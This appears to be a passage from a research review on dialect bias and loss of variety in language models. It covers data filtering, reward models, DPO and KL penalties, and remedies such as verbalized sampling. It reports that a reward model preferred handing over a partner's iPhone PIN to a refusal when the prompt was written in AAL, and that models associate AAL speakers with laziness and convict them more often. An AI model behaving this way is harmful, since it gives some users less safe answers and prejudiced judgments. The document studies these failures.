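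A classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, like the one used for GPT-3, cut 33% of home inspectors' pages and kept 38% of news correspondents'. If topic had not affected its scores, both figures would have been about 10%. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all the model-based quality filters.

Every filter favoured individuals over organisations, partly because businesses' pages were shorter and more repetitive. Lucy and colleagues had expected the reverse, since organisations can afford editors and individuals write more casually. Informal writing alone is therefore not enough to get a page removed. Language filters performed worse across regions, and one was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages from Eastern Asia as from Northern Europe. Some of those pages mixed languages, but others were in English and contained foreign names.

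The study did not measure race or dialect. It comes closest when it summarises earlier work on high school newspapers, which found that GPT-3's quality filter favoured those from wealthier, better educated and more urban areas.

### Whether a filter is needed at all

Defenders of strict filtering usually argue that it produces better models for the same amount of computing. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026) supports this for German. At every model size and training budget tested, several passes over a small, high-quality set of pages produced better models than one pass over a larger, less filtered set, and the gains continued after seven passes.

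Mohri and colleagues found that the advantage of filtering eventually disappears for larger models. They trained models of up to a billion parameters on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. Among models with at least 330 million parameters, those trained on the unfiltered sample eventually beat all the others, even at predicting text from C4 and FineWeb-Edu. Large models also tolerated documents of random letters, and adding documents with shuffled words usually improved them eventually.

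For an archive of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues project that dropping the filter would improve the model only at about 10³⁰ training operations, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. They expect filtering to remain important where computing is scarce. They did not test dialects, and dropping filters would not by itself make AAL common, since even in RedPajama-v2 only 0.18% of documents were classed as AAL.

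### Separate standards for separate varieties

A developer could instead compare each variety with its own standard. If a perplexity model were trained on AAL as well as Wikipedia, and gave "at" a probability of 0.01 after "he" instead of 0.0002, the perplexity of "he at home" would drop from 232 to 63. A simpler method would rank pages only against others in the same variety and keep the same share of each.

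Developers already do something like this for whole languages. According to *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), FineWeb2-HQ has a separate quality classifier for each of 20 languages. The paper's method extends English classifiers to other languages without new human labels, which is cheaper but carries over the English classifiers' standard of quality.

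No one seems to have published a test of a filter calibrated for African American Language (AAL). Calibrating one would first require sorting pages by dialect, but the classifier that Dodge and Deas used would fill the AAL group with search terms and rappers' names. A separate threshold for that group might then let spam through.

People may have to make some filtering decisions. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a paper on speech recognition in Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, warns that too much filtering can erase dialects, rare terms and switches between languages. For future work, it proposes keeping examples that are "hard but valid" and having native speakers decide doubtful cases.

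### Adding text from chosen sources

Developers can also deliberately add good AAL text. The obvious source is the Corpus of Regional African American Language (CORAAL), a public collection of more than 220 interviews with speakers born between 1888 and 2005, but it is tiny compared with training datasets. *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English* (2026) used the 48 interviews in which an African American interviewer knew the speaker well, since people may shift towards standard English with strangers. Those interviews contain 354,412 tokens, while C4 has 156 billion.

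A small collection can still affect a model that trains on it separately. In *DiaLLM*, Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026) further trained three open models on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English, then gave them ordinary instruction training. They did not target AAL, but one of their tests, VALUE, uses AAL features to rewrite the questions in GLUE, a standard language test. The table shows scores out of 100.

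| Model | GLUE, before → after | VALUE, before → after | Gap, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 68.4 → 64.0 | 56.1 → 65.6 | 12.3 → −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.9 → 49.3 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 9.7 → 5.5 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 62.8 → 50.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 | 10.0 → 7.1 |

The gap narrowed in every model, but only Qwen got much better at the AAL version. Llama hardly changed, and Gemma got worse at both versions, so the result is encouraging only for Qwen. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the varied English from that of the instruction training. Painter and colleagues argue that later training cannot add dialect knowledge a model never acquired, which would make the original choice of pages hard to correct. Later training can also add bias, since reward models tend to score SAE higher too.

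Curation on a much larger scale is possible where institutions cooperate. In *GPT-NL Public Corpus*, Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues (2026) assembled 36 billion tokens of Dutch found in no other training corpus, much of it with help from organisations and archives. Their sources also have gaps, because the digitised archive works are at least 100 years old and the team excluded Reddit to reduce offensive content. A similar exclusion for English could easily leave out the places where people write AAL.

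### Giving speakers a say

Deas and colleagues recommend involving AAL speakers in the choice of sources and filters, especially for medical and legal systems. They also want the benchmarks used to compare filters to include AAL, because otherwise the results give developers no reason to keep AAL text. However, collecting more of this text without speakers' consent could threaten their privacy, and a model trained on caricatures of AAL could produce more of them.

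In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) call on developers to publish how often their filters flag text about different groups, and to consult those groups. They audited four filters, including the vocabulary list used for C4. Among sentences flagged by at least one filter, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. The audit examined mentions of identity, so it cannot show how the filters treat dialect, but developers could publish the same kind of figures for AAL.

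The two linguistics students who reviewed a set of 500 sentences for the audit would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged. This figure is not an error rate for the filters, because the set deliberately included many cases on which the automatic systems disagreed and only two students reviewed it. Measuring an error rate for AAL would require a random sample of removed pages and a larger, more varied group of AAL speakers to read them.

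## Reward models and replies to speakers of African American Language

Web filters remove much of the African American Language (AAL) that a language model could have learned from. Later training can make the model less likely to use the AAL it did learn. Much of this training relies on a reward model, a second model that scores replies to prompts. To build one, developers collect pairs of replies to the same prompt, ask people to mark the better one, and train the reward model to give it the higher score. The language model then writes its own replies, and training makes the kinds of reply that score well more probable.

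Suppose a chatbot drafts both "He is at home" and the AAL form, "He at home", and the reward model scores the first at 2.0 and the second at 1.5. Training will shift probability towards the first. Over thousands of prompts, a small difference like this could make the AAL form very rare, even if no developer meant to remove it.

A reward score is not a probability, so a reward model acts as a likelihood gate only to the extent that it gives improbable wording lower scores. One common method does not score raw probability at all. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on the marked pairs without a separate reward model, and the trained chatbot can then score replies itself:

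score = log [P_trained(reply | prompt) / P_reference(reply | prompt)]

If training doubles the probability of a Standard American English (SAE) reply from 0.001 to 0.002 and of an AAL reply from 0.00001 to 0.00002, both replies get the same score, although the AAL reply is still a hundred times less probable.

### The same replies in two dialects

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse reply. They then converted the prompts and replies into African American Language (AAL) with software that applied ten grammar rules and ten spelling rules.

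All 17 reward models picked the better reply less often in the African American Language (AAL) version. The drop averaged 4 percentage points, reached 7 at most, and was statistically significant for 12 models. One model scored a refusal above a reply that gave a PIN when the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", but it scored the reply "1234" above the refusal when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" A chatbot trained on such scores could learn to give AAL speakers less safe answers.

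Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of AAL texts with their SAE counterparts' scores. The table shows how many models had a significant difference in each direction.

| Texts compared | SAE scored higher | AAL scored higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies turned into AAL by rules | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| The same replies, after an AAL prompt | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| AAL written or spoken by people | 6 | 9 | 2 |

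The last row casts doubt on the first two. The reward models may have penalised the artificial AAL partly because it was unnatural. In an earlier study, AAL-speaking linguistics students rated the output of the spelling rules only 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. But the human texts were mostly tweets, which the models scored without a prompt, so they are a poor substitute for chatbot replies. A fair test would need replies written by AAL speakers.

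The second row is the evidence that reward models steer conversations towards SAE. In 13 of the 17 models, the preference for SAE was only slightly weaker after an AAL prompt than after an SAE one, so matching the user's dialect did little to help an AAL reply.

Choosing a more accurate reward model may not help. The most accurate one in the study scored 89% on SAE text but 4 points lower on AAL, and it strongly favoured SAE replies. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) similarly concludes that a good score on standard reward benchmarks is not enough to judge a model's social bias, and that developers must test for it separately.

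### From tokens to answers

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang (2026) looked for differences between SAE and AAL at each stage of building and using a model. Most of the tests used 1,200 reasoning problems in both dialects.

The first stage splits text into tokens. A tokeniser might keep "building" whole but split "buildin'" into "build", "in" and an apostrophe. In a set of tweets, AAL needed about 0.07 more tokens per word than SAE. This small difference does not seem to cause the differences at later stages. When Yang split the problems into single characters for nine models, the accuracy gap between the dialects widened in five models and narrowed in four.

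The models' next-token predictions were also more uncertain for AAL text, with higher average entropy on the AAL version in 93% of pairs, whether the models read ordinary tokens or single characters. Higher entropy alone does not show that the words people wrote were less probable, but they were in a separate test of nine base models. Those models' average loss, the negative log probability per token, was about 0.56 higher on AAL, so their perplexity was about 75% higher. A perplexity cutoff that ignored dialect would therefore put AAL at a disadvantage.

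Yang also compared gradients, which are the changes that training on a text would make to a model's internal weights. On a scale where 1 means identical direction, the AAL and SAE versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, compared with 0.57 for two unrelated SAE problems. Yang concludes that AAL is harder for models to learn from than unrelated SAE text, but the test does not establish this. A base model learns to predict wording, so two wordings of the same problem should produce different changes. Showing how quickly models learn from each text would require training them on it, which Yang did not do.

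Yang gave ten reward models the same correct answer after the SAE and AAL versions of each question. Five models scored the answer significantly higher after SAE, three scored it higher after AAL, and two showed no significant difference. On average, answers to programming problems scored 0.43 points higher after SAE, while answers to logic and planning problems scored 0.08 and 0.14 points higher after AAL. There was no significant difference for mathematics. All these effects were small relative to the spread of the scores. Yang varied only the dialect of the question, so these results do not contradict the finding of Mire and colleagues about replies in AAL.

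Yang then used ten reward models to score single tokens as answers to the question "What, in one word or subword, is the greatest thing ever?" Some tokens, such as "wanna" and "lil", appeared only in the AAL texts, and others, such as "Calculate" and "regardless", only in the SAE texts. Nine of the ten models gave the AAL tokens higher average scores. Yang takes this as evidence that any penalty depends on context rather than on particular words. But the two sets of tokens also differ in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any dialect. The result is still evidence against the idea that reward models give lower scores to every unfamiliar token.

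Finally, Yang measured accuracy on the problems. All eight models tested did worse on AAL, with or without step-by-step reasoning. The table gives some of the results with reasoning.

| Model | SAE | AAL | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1% | 88.0% | −3.1 |
| Qwen-3 27B | 92.3% | 87.9% | −4.4 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 81.1% | 79.6% | −1.5 |
| Llama-3 70B | 73.7% | 69.3% | −4.4 |
| Llama-3 8B | 55.9% | 50.2% | −5.7 |

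### Improbable wording or learned prejudice

Yang's results suggest that improbability alone doesn't explain why models do worse on AAL. Deleting 15% of the characters from the SAE problems roughly doubled their perplexity, while rewriting them in AAL raised it by 65%. Yet the AAL versions lowered accuracy by 3.09 points, and none of the misspellings, odd capitals or translations that Yang tried lowered it by more than 1.23. Models may handle missing letters more easily than unfamiliar grammar. Some of the AAL rewrites may also have made the problems slightly harder.

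Three of the 17 models in the study by Mire and colleagues have DPO in their names. DPO scores divide out a reply's original probability, yet all three models scored the SAE replies above the artificial AAL, so low starting probability is not enough to explain the penalty. On the human texts, though, all three scored AAL higher.

Some evidence suggests that reward models favour familiar wording. *One Bias After Another* (2026) found them sensitive to the writing styles of particular AI models, and warns that training could reward familiar phrasing over quality. It did not test human dialects.

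Models also associate AAL with bad character, which is harder to explain by rarity. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave 12 versions of older models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, a tweet in AAL or SAE without mentioning race. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream" and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream". The researchers then measured the probability of different adjectives after prompts such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be".

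AAL raised the probability of words such as "lazy", "stupid" and "ignorant". These associations were more negative than any that psychologists had recorded among Americans since 1933. When the prompts explicitly mentioned African Americans, the associations were much more positive. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models convicted in 68.7% of cases when the text was in AAL and 62.1% when it was in SAE.

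Hofmann and colleagues tested whether any unusual text would have the same effect. Neither Appalachian English nor text with random noise could account for the stereotypes. Larger models predicted AAL better (they had lower perplexity on it) but had stronger covert prejudice, which should have weakened if improbability were the main cause. GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, had more positive overt stereotypes than GPT-3, but its covert stereotypes were not significantly different.

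Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, found small effects in the same direction in ten open models. They gave the models 260 statements in SAE, AAL, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin, and asked them to describe the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. Compared with SAE, AAL made negative adjectives about 17% more probable and positive ones about 11% less probable. Replacing the statement with a trivial detail, such as whether the person liked red or blue, changed the probabilities nearly as much. Across the three varieties other than SAE, the effects of dialect were only 1.03 to 1.51 times as large as the effects of these details.

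Abdullah and Orji also report a correlation of 0.92 between a variety's perplexity and its penalty, but this is weak support for the likelihood explanation because it rests on four averages, one for each variety, and SAE's penalty is zero by definition. With four points, a correlation that strong would appear by chance about 8% of the time. Perplexity also can't explain why the penalties differed in content. As neighbours, AAL speakers were most strongly associated with "shady", and Pidgin speakers with "foreign". Low probability may well make AAL harder for a model to process, but these associations look like stereotypes learned from text.

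*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that a model's judgments of an AAL tweet and an SAE tweet differed more when it judged them together than when it judged each alone. This could matter wherever developers use a language model instead of people to choose between two replies.

### Dialect words in generated text

Even without a reward model, a chatbot's own probabilities can turn AAL into SAE. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open instruction-trained models on continuations of tweets. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". Over the full set of tests, all six favoured SAE continuations even when the preceding text was in AAL. Constructions such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference for SAE.

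The AAL came from real tweets, so the dialect is not artificial. However, another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote the SAE versions, which may have made them unusually predictable to the models under test.

A decoder can still produce the less probable AAL word if its cutoff is low enough. Suppose a model gives "I'm" a probability of 0.40 at this point and "Imma" 0.03. Min-p sampling with a setting of 0.1 has a cutoff of 0.04 and removes "Imma", while a fixed floor of 0.02 keeps it.

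No published study appears to have measured how often truncation excludes dialect words. The test that Garcés Arias and colleagues used on fiction, news and encyclopedia articles would work for AAL too. Researchers could run it on texts by AAL speakers and on human translations of them into SAE, then compare how often each rule removes the writer's word. The higher perplexity of AAL is a reason to expect more exclusions, but it isn't enough to estimate how many.

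### Should a chatbot reply in AAL?

Many AAL speakers might not want a remedy that rewards AAL replies to AAL prompts. Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Finding A Voice*, built nine text chatbots by having three language models each rewrite SAE replies with a low, medium or high amount of AAL. Twelve university students who used AAL frequently rated these chatbots and the SAE version. The SAE version scored best on every measure, and its lead was particularly large for trustworthiness and suitability for the chatbot's role. Replies with the most AAL generally scored worst.

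Much of this may be a reaction to bad imitation. The strongest versions averaged more than three respellings per turn to suggest pronunciation, and raters said most of the models sounded like a young man, although the intended character was a middle-aged woman. In a separate test of spoken replies with eight raters, an African American voice reading SAE text did better than a standard American voice. With a little AAL added to the wording, the African American voice still beat the standard voice on warmth, similarity to the rater and willingness to use the chatbot. The raters all came from one university and judged prepared conversations, so the study doesn't show what AAL speakers in general want. The study also included no replies written by an AAL speaker, which might have scored differently.

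Speakers of other varieties have similar reservations. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) covers nine national varieties of English, including Irish, Indian and Nigerian English but not AAL. Native speakers, linguists where possible, went through the grammatical features listed in eWAVE, a reference atlas of English varieties, and judged how common each feature was and whether a chatbot should use it. For one variety, they rejected as many as 90% of the features for chatbot replies.

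That figure is a maximum, and it covers only grammar. Some of the listed features, such as "thou" in Irish English, were also out of date. But even common features could be unwelcome. Every annotator said that people often use "like" as a filler word but that a chatbot should not.

This is not a preference for SAE. Oh and colleagues designed chatbot replies that kept local spelling and vocabulary, such as "hot press" for an Irish linen closet, but left out grammar that the annotators had rejected. Other native speakers preferred these replies in about 81% of comparisons, and preferred replies written the way users talk in only 4%.

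A chatbot that speaks SAE can understand another dialect and accept it as valid without imitating it. In AAL, "She be working late" means that she regularly works late. A chatbot that understands AAL will not take it to mean that she is working late now. If the sentence is in a user's short story, a chatbot that accepts AAL will not change it to "She is working late" when proofreading.

Reward models' preference for SAE replies is the least worrying of these findings, since many users may want a chatbot to reply in SAE. That reason does not excuse lower accuracy on AAL questions, associating AAL with laziness, or rewriting a user's words unasked. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* cites a study in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

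The proposed remedies also serve different purposes. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* proposes training a model to give an AAL tweet the same score as its SAE version, which targets prejudice without changing the dialect the chatbot uses. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* adjusts a model's internal states as it runs to make AAL continuations more probable after AAL text. This shifted the models' preferences about twice as far as the best alternative tested and needed no retraining. It would suit a user who wants help continuing a story in AAL, but if a developer left it on for every reply, it could produce the kind of imitation that Finch's raters marked down. Another study that the paper cites found that Black users wanted to choose when a model uses AAL.

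## Preference tuning against a reference model and the loss of variety

A chatbot trained only to maximize a reward model's score could drift into strange text that scores well. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the score as the chatbot's probabilities move away from the reference model's. The penalty helps keep the text coherent, but it also acts as a soft likelihood threshold, because an answer that was improbable under the reference model needs a higher reward than a probable one to become equally common.

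### How the penalty works

Training a chatbot against a reward model built from people's choices has the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For each prompt, it looks for the response probabilities π that maximise

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref stands for the reference model's probabilities, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ:

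KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the sum over all responses y of π(y) × log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

The KL divergence is zero if the two models agree completely. If the reference model chooses evenly between two replies and the trained model always gives the first, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. With β = 0.1, that change increases the training objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.069.

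The best possible π has a simple form. Since R(y) is the same as β × log exp(R(y)/β), the reward and the penalty fit into one sum:

−β × the sum of π(y) × log [π(y) / (π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β))]

The terms in the inner brackets do not add up to one, but dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into probabilities and changes the sum only by a constant. What remains is −β times a KL divergence. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the optimum is

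π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(R(y)/β) / Z

An answer's new probability is proportional to its reference probability times exp(reward/β). DPO, which needs no separate reward model, aims at the same optimum.

Suppose the reference model tells a stock joke 1,000 times as often as an unusual one. If both jokes receive the same reward, the exponential factor is the same for both, so the ratio stays at 1,000 to 1 whatever the value of β. The unusual joke needs an extra reward of β × log 1,000, or about 6.9β, to be as likely as the stock joke.

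| Extra reward for the unusual joke | Stock : unusual, β = 0.1 | Stock : unusual, β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 : 1 | 1,000 : 1 |
| 0.05 | 607 : 1 | 6.7 : 1 |
| 0.1 | 368 : 1 | 1 : 22 |
| 0.69 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 10²⁷ |

Weakening the penalty for departing from the reference model helps an unusual answer only if it scores higher than the common ones. It also makes tiny differences in reward decisive, even if they are only noise in the reward model.

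### Collapse by design

Mode collapse occurs when a model's outputs concentrate on a few typical responses. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the optimum above and concludes that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula and conclude nearly the opposite.

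The optimum gives some probability to every response that the reference model could produce, so it excludes none of them completely. But the probability can be extremely small. GX-Chen and colleagues describe a β of 0.001 as common. At that setting, if two responses start out equally probable and their rewards differ by 0.1, the better one ends up more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. With common settings, therefore, some high-reward responses often have a low probability at the optimum, and even unlimited computing power and perfect training would not change this.

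GX-Chen and colleagues show that swapping the two distributions in the KL penalty doesn't protect variety here, even though machine-learning textbooks describe the usual KL divergence as "mode-seeking" and the swapped version as "mass-covering". When two responses have equal rewards, both versions leave them in their original ratio.

"Designed to mode collapse" is a little strong for the case of equal rewards, though, because the 1,000 to 1 ratio existed before training and the penalty only preserves it. The abstract of the conference version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes the milder claim that common settings "tend to" concentrate the probability.

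Actual training can also lose more variety than the formula requires. GX-Chen and colleagues rewarded a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, equally for answering "1" or "2". With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one run ended up giving a single answer, usually "1", which the original model preferred. The formula cannot explain a run that settled on "2", since equal rewards should have preserved the preference for "1".

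*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss of variety to maximising average reward. On this account, the reward term drives the model towards a few outcomes and the KL penalty only counteracts this, so developers have to tune the penalty carefully. The proposed remedy divides each outcome's reward by its current probability. A rare success then counts for more than a common one, and the model should learn to produce outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

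### Typicality bias

The joke example assumed that raters don't care how predictable a reply is. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that they do. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what is familiar and easy to process. If raters carry this habit into their work, the reward has two parts:

R(y) = R_true(y) + α × log π_ref(y)

R_true is the real quality of the response, and α measures how much raters favour probable text. Putting this into the formula for the optimum gives

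π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(R_true(y)/β)

This raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than one, as lowering the temperature does. If α equals β, the power is 2, and a ratio of 1,000 to 1 between two equally good jokes becomes 1,000,000 to 1. The unusual joke would have to be better by 13.8β, twice as much as before, to become as likely as the other.

To measure α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness scores and tested whether the response with the higher average log probability per token was also rated more helpful. They estimated α at 0.57 using one large base model and 0.65 using another, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A response's chance of being rated more helpful was 17 to 19 percentage points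 higher when the difference in log probability was one standard deviation above the mean than when it was one below.

They also checked four other preference datasets with five smaller base models. The models gave the preferred response the higher probability in roughly 54% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 had labelled one of these datasets, so AI raters may share the bias.

There is good evidence that preferred responses are more predictable, but it's less clear how much of this is bias. Helpfulness depends on more than correctness, and clear writing is probably easier to predict than muddled writing, so some of α may reflect real quality.

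The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the formula uses the log probability of the whole response, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured α using the average per token. For two responses of N tokens each, an α measured per token gives a power of 1 + α/(Nβ). With an α of 0.57 and a β of 0.1, this is 6.7 for a one-token answer but only about 1.06 for a 100-token one. The first would turn odds of 1,000 to 1 into about 10²⁰ to 1, and the second into about 1,500 to 1. Typicality bias could therefore easily explain why a model always names the same city, but it explains less well why its long stories resemble each other.

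### Which stage of training removes variety

Zhang and colleagues also measured variety at each stage of training in Tulu 3, an open 70-billion-parameter model whose developers released the intermediate versions. They asked each version for many continuations of the same poem and scored how much these differed in meaning, from 0% for identical to 100%. The score fell from 45.4% for the base model to 20.8% after supervised training on example replies, and to 10.8% after DPO.

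Preference training halved the remaining variety, which fits the theory. But the larger drop came earlier, in supervised training, when the model learned to imitate example replies without using raters' preferences. The stage with the larger drop varies between models. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) cites research in which some model families lost most of their variety in supervised training and others in DPO. It also cites a study in which RLHF reduced variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference to variety in following instructions.

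### The "Artificial Hivemind"

The best-known evidence of sameness in current chatbots' responses is *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), which collected 26,000 real user requests with no single right answer, such as requests for ideas. Individual models repeatedly gave similar responses to the same request, and responses from different models were also strikingly similar.

They also gathered 31,250 human ratings, 25 for each example. Reward models matched these ratings less well on responses that divided the raters, even when overall quality was comparable. This is a particular problem for unusual writing. A story that half of readers love and half dislike may have the same average rating as one that everyone finds passable, and a single reward score cannot distinguish them.

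Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute much of this in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* *Artificial Hivemind* reported that models' responses to its leading example, "Write a metaphor involving time", fell into two clusters. Schaeffer and colleagues examined the responses with several methods, including labelling what each response compared time to, and none supported the two-cluster description. Time was also one of the least varied topics they tested, which made it a favourable example for the theory.

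Schaeffer and colleagues' objection to the baseline is more serious. Jiang and colleagues compared the similarity of responses to one prompt with the similarity of responses to unrelated prompts. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than a metaphor resembles a recipe, however original the writers are. A better baseline would be responses that people wrote to the same prompt. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the hivemind is real.

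### Elara, Elias and the nurse

Character names are easier to count than metaphors. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, had 20 language models write 44,782 stories in four languages, with 88,919 named characters. Certain names, such as Elara and Elias, recur constantly. Their measure is the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories share a name:

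collision probability = the sum over all names of c × (c − 1) / [N × (N − 1)]

Here c is the number of characters with a given name and N is the total number of characters. If four characters are called Elara, Elara, Elias and Tom, the collision probability is 2/12, or about 17%. With ordinary prompts, the collision probability averaged 7.3%, about what you would get by choosing evenly among 14 names. Switching on a model's reasoning mode made no difference.

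Banning the most overused names led the models to overuse other names instead. It also more than halved the share of names that appear in civil registers, as the models produced more invented ones.

A method called speculative naming worked much better. The model first writes a story with placeholders instead of names, then proposes five sets of names with a probability for each. A program scores every name by how often it has appeared in the model's ordinary stories or in the current batch, whichever is higher. It then draws a set at random, with weights proportional to

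stated probability × exp(−λ × total score)

Suppose the model gives "Elara" a probability of 0.5 and "Maren" 0.1, and their scores are 0.10 and 0. With λ = 50, the weights are about 0.003 and 0.1, so the program picks "Maren" about 97% of the time. This makes the names a model uses most less likely without excluding them. Across all the models, the full method reduced the collision probability to 0.4%. Drafting with placeholders and asking for several sets of names reduced it by 89% on their own. Mozo Quesada and colleagues leave open whether the stories are still just as alike in everything but their names.

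According to Mozo Quesada and colleagues, Hamilton and Mimno traced one such pattern, stories about Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's later training data. A model that learns a cliché from its examples can repeat it without biased raters or a KL penalty.

Sameness can also follow social stereotypes. Rios-Sialer (2026), in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for a love story about a nurse. By default, the nurse was a woman in a relationship with a man. When the opening made the nurse male, more of the relationships were between men. In some stories that began with "nurse and his partner", the nurse was still a woman. Rios-Sialer argues that AI safety should treat such narrowing as a central concern. The experiment did not compare the model with its base version, so it can't show whether preference training or the original training text was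 responsible.

### People who write with AI

Some of this sameness reaches human writing. Skobelev and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser in which help from generative AI made stories more similar to one another but raised their individual ratings, so each writer had a good reason to use it.

They also cite two studies that compared AI users with others. Padmakumar and He found that people who wrote essays with InstructGPT, an early model trained on human feedback, produced less varied content. Anderson and colleagues found that ChatGPT users had more ideas, and more detailed ones, than people who used a different creativity tool, but the ideas differed less from person to person. All three studies date from 2024 and used models that are now old.

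### Models that vary too much

Skobelev and colleagues question whether language models are always less varied than people. They compare the chance that two of a model's answers to the same prompt match with the chance that two human answers match:

R = the model's collision probability / the human collision probability

An R of 2 means the model has half as many effective choices as people, and an R below 1 means it varies too much. For longer answers, a similarity score between 0 and 1 replaces exact matching.

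Four small instruction-trained models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, were tested on three large social surveys. Three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, so their answers varied too little. On programming problems, the medians ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one model's solutions were more varied than those of human programmers.

Further training on human answers corrected both faults. On the surveys, all four models ended up with ratios close to 1, and on the programming problems the ratios moved towards 1 from both sides. Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the error:

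|human collision probability − model's collision probability| ≤ √KL(human ‖ model)

If people effectively choose among ten equally common answers, their collision probability is 0.1. A model with a KL divergence of 0.01 from them can have a collision probability of at most 0.2, which corresponds to five equally common answers. As training brings the divergence towards zero, the gap between the two collision probabilities must disappear.

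This is good evidence that sameness is not built into language models. It does not contradict GX-Chen and colleagues, because Skobelev and colleagues trained their models to imitate human answers, not to maximise a reward. They note that the effects of preference training persist however much preference data developers collect.

A model can also have the right amount of variety and still give the wrong answers. If 70% of people agree with a survey statement and 30% disagree, the collision probability is 0.58, and it would be the same for a model that reversed the two percentages. Imitation requires a good sample of the answers people would give, which is easier to find for a survey than for a story nobody has written yet.

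### Asking for a distribution

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no training. Verbalized sampling asks the model for several responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response. A user could write:

"Give me five opening lines for a story about a bear, each with its probability. Choose them at random from everything you might write."

To get more unusual responses, the user can ask the model for only those with a probability below 10%. In tests, lower limits produced more varied responses. The model generates these probabilities as part of its text, and they may not match the ones it computes for each token.

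The explanation assumes a model that has collapsed completely and always gives its most probable reply. If asked for a joke, it tells its most probable joke. If asked for five, it gives its most probable list, which at least contains five different jokes. If asked for jokes with probabilities, it gives its most probable description of how often different jokes occur, which can resemble what it learned in pretraining. When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the result was close to how often the states appear in the RedPajama web-text corpus (KL divergence 0.12).

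That is more varied than answering "California" every time, but it still reflects how often people write about each state on the web, so a rarely mentioned state will get a low probability. Verbalized sampling can undo much of the loss of variety caused by later training, but it leaves the pretrained model's biases in place.

For example, when the story had to begin "Without a goodbye", ordinary prompting produced three stories in which a woman called Elara had vanished, leaving one side of the bed cold. Verbalized sampling produced stories about an email from a friend who was moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

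Human judges rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One response per request | A list of responses | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

Asking for a list produced almost the whole gain for jokes but hardly helped for stories, where asking for probabilities made a difference. Verbalized sampling raised an automatic measure of variety in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times its level under ordinary prompting. The final preference-trained Tulu model kept about two-thirds of the base model's variety with verbalized sampling, compared with just under a quarter with ordinary prompting.

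The extra variety can help when training other models. Zhang and colleagues generated sets of 1,000 mathematics problems and trained three small models on them. Models trained on problems requested one at a time averaged 30.6% accuracy on three tests, below the baseline of 32.8%. The average was 34.3% with problems from a list prompt and 36.1% with problems from verbalized sampling.

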